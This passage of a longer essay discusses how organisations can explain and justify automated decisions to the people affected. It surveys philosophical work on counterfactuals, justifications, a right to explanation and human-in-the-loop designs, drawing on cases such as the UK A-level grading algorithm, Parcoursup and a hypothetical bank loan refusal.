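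One of Pamuk's examples is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, after school-leaving exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm, which did not use machine learning, used each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their students and the students' earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. One of these students might have learned from a counterfactual that a higher rank in her school would have earned her an A. That would have encouraged her to outdo her classmates without revealing that the algorithm favoured other schools. The government's account of its aims was more useful, because people could connect those aims to the results. It had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution of grades close to that of previous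 years. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

Pamuk credits the government's justification with helping the public assign responsibility. That is plausible, but students had already seen their grades, and many would have protested whatever the government said. The case does show that a lawful system can be hard to defend. According to Pamuk, the algorithm was properly authorised and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. People objected because it favoured private schools over state schools.

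The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the risk that a child in one Pennsylvania county is being mistreated. The county published much of its data and invited outside evaluations, and researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased against Black or poor families. Pamuk thinks this left the matter to experts, because county officials never defended their choices in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

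Pamuk also argues that counterfactuals can strengthen the organisation that gives them. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students whose posts matched. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Suppose the department told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted two particular phrases. Other students would learn what not to write, without learning whether the policy was defensible. The bank's applicant is in a similar but milder position, because she can follow the advice to earn $8,000 more but can't question it.

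A private bank is harder to hold to account in this way, since its customers can't vote its managers out. Even for a public lender, the approach needs critical citizens and working ways to sanction officials, as Pamuk accepts. If most voters live in the mill town, they may be content with a formula that works well there.

Taylor doubts that automated systems can give reasons and recommends judging their decisions by their outcomes instead. On this view, asking an opaque system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on someone. If a system consistently favours the rich, critics can object without first finding out why. Taylor compares this approach to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which defines it by what women face rather than by what misogynists think.

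Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would promote fairness and protect people's autonomy. The port applicant would get part of what she needs, because repayment figures would reveal the bank's mistake. But she couldn't learn from them what to do if the bank refused to change its formula, and the explanation "$8,000 more income" would still be useful for that.

Explanations can also suggest which of the system's features need defending. In one of Taylor's examples, a mortgage applicant learns that the lender refused her partly because she has no long-term loan history. Loan history may matter because it shows that people borrow responsibly, or only because richer people tend to have more of it. The second reason is less fair and could entrench inequality. The explanation doesn't show which is true, but she or a journalist can use it to ask the lender a specific question.

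### Reasons addressed to the applicant

A justification of the system applies to the applicant as one of many people. Buijsman objects that design publicity helps people challenge a whole system but not a single decision, which can be wrong even if the system is acceptable. Several researchers have therefore tried to design justifications for the individual.

Henin and Le Métayer argue that a justification must appeal to a standard outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation. A bank tells an applicant that it refused him because his debts exceed 45% of his income, the limit in its credit policy, which follows a national regulation. He replies that he has just got a permanent job with a higher income. The bank answers that the limit exists to prevent people from taking on too much debt, and that it has to apply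 the same standard to everyone.

This gives the applicant a rule, its purpose and a chance to respond, none of which he would get from LIME. It also lets him see that the bank's answer is poor. Debt payments of €960 a month would be 48% of his old income of €2,000, but only 38% of a new income of €2,500. Applying the same standard to everyone would be a reason to approve him, as long as he can prove his new income.

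In 2021 Henin and Le Métayer also proposed letting people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the system's own. Buijsman objects that when a model is opaque, nobody knows exactly where its rule separates one decision from another, so it is hard to say how the alternative differs or why it is better. That matters if the bank wants to prevent similar mistakes, but less to the port applicant, who could propose a rule that takes the town into account. The bank could compare the two rules' results without fully understanding its model if it had repayment records for people with scores like hers.

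Tajouri and colleagues think that a justification doesn't always need an outside norm. They describe four kinds:

- A technical justification shows that the system is scientifically sound.
- A norm-oriented justification shows that it complies with legal or moral norms.
- An expressive justification appeals to values that the recipient shares.
- A communicative justification consists of an exchange of arguments with the recipient.

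Students in France have applied to university through a national platform called Parcoursup since 2018. The ministry offers technical help, but students want advice about which courses to apply for. The ministry says the platform complies with the law, but rejected students think their good grades should have earned them a place. It also presents the platform as an efficient way to match students with courses, while families complain that no human being has considered their child. A single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short time, so universities send standard replies instead of having a conversation.

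Some replies also conceal the real basis for the decision. Two researchers cited by Tajouri and colleagues say that regulations forbid universities to select master's students by their grades, but the director of one law programme told the two researchers that selection depends on grades in practice. The platform for master's degrees tells rejected students that they reached a "satisfactory level", while those admitted reached an "excellent level". This message is addressed to an individual and has the form of a justification, but the student can't do anything with it.

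In the French case, the ministry's justifications fail to persuade people, but that doesn't show whether the decisions were right. When places are limited, some good students will miss out under any fair procedure, and even a long conversation might not persuade them. Tajouri and colleagues consider dialogue the most promising approach, but acknowledge that French universities are short of staff.

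In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose a simpler alternative, a short document that describes the norms and values behind a system. They think it should be normative, present arguments from several points of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the organisation and the reader. Their design example concerns software that the Austrian employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, until the project was halted in 2020. One sheet gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating can harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that the employment service said had guided the system's development.

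Kolářová and Schmude suggest that a further sheet could describe whether the system met those principles. A jobseeker would need that sheet most, because a list of principles shows only how the organisation wants to be seen. In an equivalent sheet, the bank might answer the question "Does our score work equally well everywhere?" It could report that a single formula treats all applicants alike, but that people with the same score repay more often in the port, which would give the applicant an argument to bring to the bank.

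Kolářová and Schmude warn that an organisation can write a justification that satisfies readers while its system discriminates, so they want people to get explanations as well. A post-hoc explanation can test whether a justification is honest, because it may mention a factor that the bank denied using in its letter.

In a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues, people in one community helped design a system for distributing donated food. Participants could choose which values the system should prioritise, such as access to food or travel time. This made them more willing to accept decisions that sent donations to someone else. The rule also had an authority that few lending formulas have, because the people it affected had helped choose it.

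Writing or discussing a justification for every decision would be expensive, and Babic and colleagues don't think every decision needs one. Nobody needs a justification for each trade by an automated trading system, but people have a much stronger claim to one when a decision concerns scarce medical care. For decisions between these extremes, an organisation could give justifications only to people who request them. Babic and colleagues argue that having to write a justification exposes the decision to scrutiny, makes the organisation stop and think, and shows respect for the person it turned down. They doubt that machines should write it, although one of them, Savulescu, co-wrote the proposal for a second model that generates arguments for the first model's decisions.

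### Is there a right to an explanation?

A person could benefit from an explanation without having a right to one. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the decisions. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

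Vredenburgh, who recounts the case in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people like these teachers do have a right to an explanation. On the theory of rights used there, a right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest in this case is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which has three parts:

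- Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, for example when they are writing the rules.
- Agency is the ability to plan ahead and meet the rules.
- Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards.

This interest is strongest when an institution has power over people and they can't realistically avoid it. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute important goods, so a bank could qualify.

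Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is a general right to an explanation. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025): 'No right to an explanation'*, a notice from MINT, the research group with which both are affiliated.

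Taylor also worries that adequate explanations of automated decisions would require companies to be far more open than anyone expected bank managers to be. The case for a right to such explanations therefore has to be strong enough to justify changes across whole industries.

The word "explanation" makes this dispute look simpler than it is, as the port applicant's case shows. A right to a post-hoc explanation of her score would not give her the evidence she needs to contest the refusal, which is in the bank's records. Karlan and Kugelberg's objections are therefore persuasive when the goal is accountability.

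But in *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh argues for more than an account of one score. The paper calls for explanations of an institution's rules, including the normative reasons for them, and for information about what causes its decisions across the population. Independent experts would provide this information free of charge. Other writers call much of this justification. The applicant would learn that the bank lends when at least 90% of similar people repay, and an expert might notice that the port already meets this standard.

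A sceptic could still say that auditors should protect her instead. If a regulator compared repayment in the two towns and made the bank change its formula, she would get her loan without learning anything about the rule. That would serve accountability, possibly better than a complaint from her. It would do less for her agency, because she also has to decide whether to pay off her debt, look for a better job or apply elsewhere, and an auditor can't make those choices for her. It wouldn't give her a voice in the rules either. The strongest case for a right to information about the decision in her case is therefore that it helps her plan. An ordinary counterfactual may be enough for that, if it is faithful and states its conditions.

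This still leaves the demand for reasons that justify the particular refusal. Babic and colleagues think that a right to a justification matters more to people than a right to an explanation. When the bank has only a general rule, the reason it can give for refusing the applicant is that the rule covers her and it knows of nothing that makes her an exception. That reason is sound only if the bank has let her say what might make her an exception, so a right to reasons about the particular case is hard to separate from a right to be heard.

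### A decision that a person can explain without the model

Buijsman agrees that people need explanations of individual decisions but doubts that current methods can explain opaque models well enough. Buijsman's solution is to change what the model does, so that a person makes the final decision and can explain it fully without mentioning the model. Three existing designs come close to this:

- **Sepsis.** Instead of estimating whether a patient has sepsis, the software suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. Doctors then base their diagnosis on tests they understand.
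- **Breast cancer screening.** One radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently, and the patient has further tests if either of them finds something suspicious. In a Swedish trial, this saved radiologists' time and detected more cancers than the usual arrangement with two radiologists.
- **Insurance claims.** The software approves claims with high scores automatically. All the others go to an employee, who assesses them without any help from the AI and ends up paying a sizeable share of them.

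A bank could easily adapt the insurance design. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the model approves 600. Loan officers assess the other 400 without seeing the scores. If each assessment takes half an hour, the officers spend 200 hours instead of the 500 they would need to assess everyone. Only an officer can refuse a loan, so every refused applicant can ask the person responsible for reasons, dispute them and mention facts that the model had no input for. For example, the port applicant could explain that employers in her town are hiring.

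She might still be refused for a bad reason. An officer could decide that she owes too much, as the formula did, and would have no records of people like her in the port to suggest otherwise. Officers may also be less accurate than the model, which is London's concern. Buijsman concedes that there is no objection based on outcomes to an opaque system that produces better results despite the difficulties of using it. The remaining objection would be that people lose control over decisions that shape their lives. How much accuracy to give up to preserve that control is a moral question, and the answer probably differs between a small loan and a cancer diagnosis.

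The model also affects who is refused. Imagine two applicants who are equally likely to repay. The model approves one automatically and sends the other to an officer, who turns her down. The officer's reasons may explain the refusal, but they don't explain why only one of the applicants needed an officer's approval. To explain that, the bank has to refer to the model. Post-hoc explanations would be useful evidence here. If they showed that women needed a higher income than men to avoid a review, the bank would have to fix the screening, even if its officers treated everyone fairly.

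Buijsman says that nobody needs to contest an approved insurance claim. This is reasonable if one person's approval takes nothing from anyone else, as with most insurance claims and many loans. It doesn't hold for kidneys, because moving one patient up the queue moves others down. Software might automatically give some patients the first 50 places and leave doctors to rank the other 50. Tom could then get a careful human explanation of why he was seventh in the doctors' ranking, but he would be 57th overall, and the hospital would still have to justify the software's choice of the first 50.
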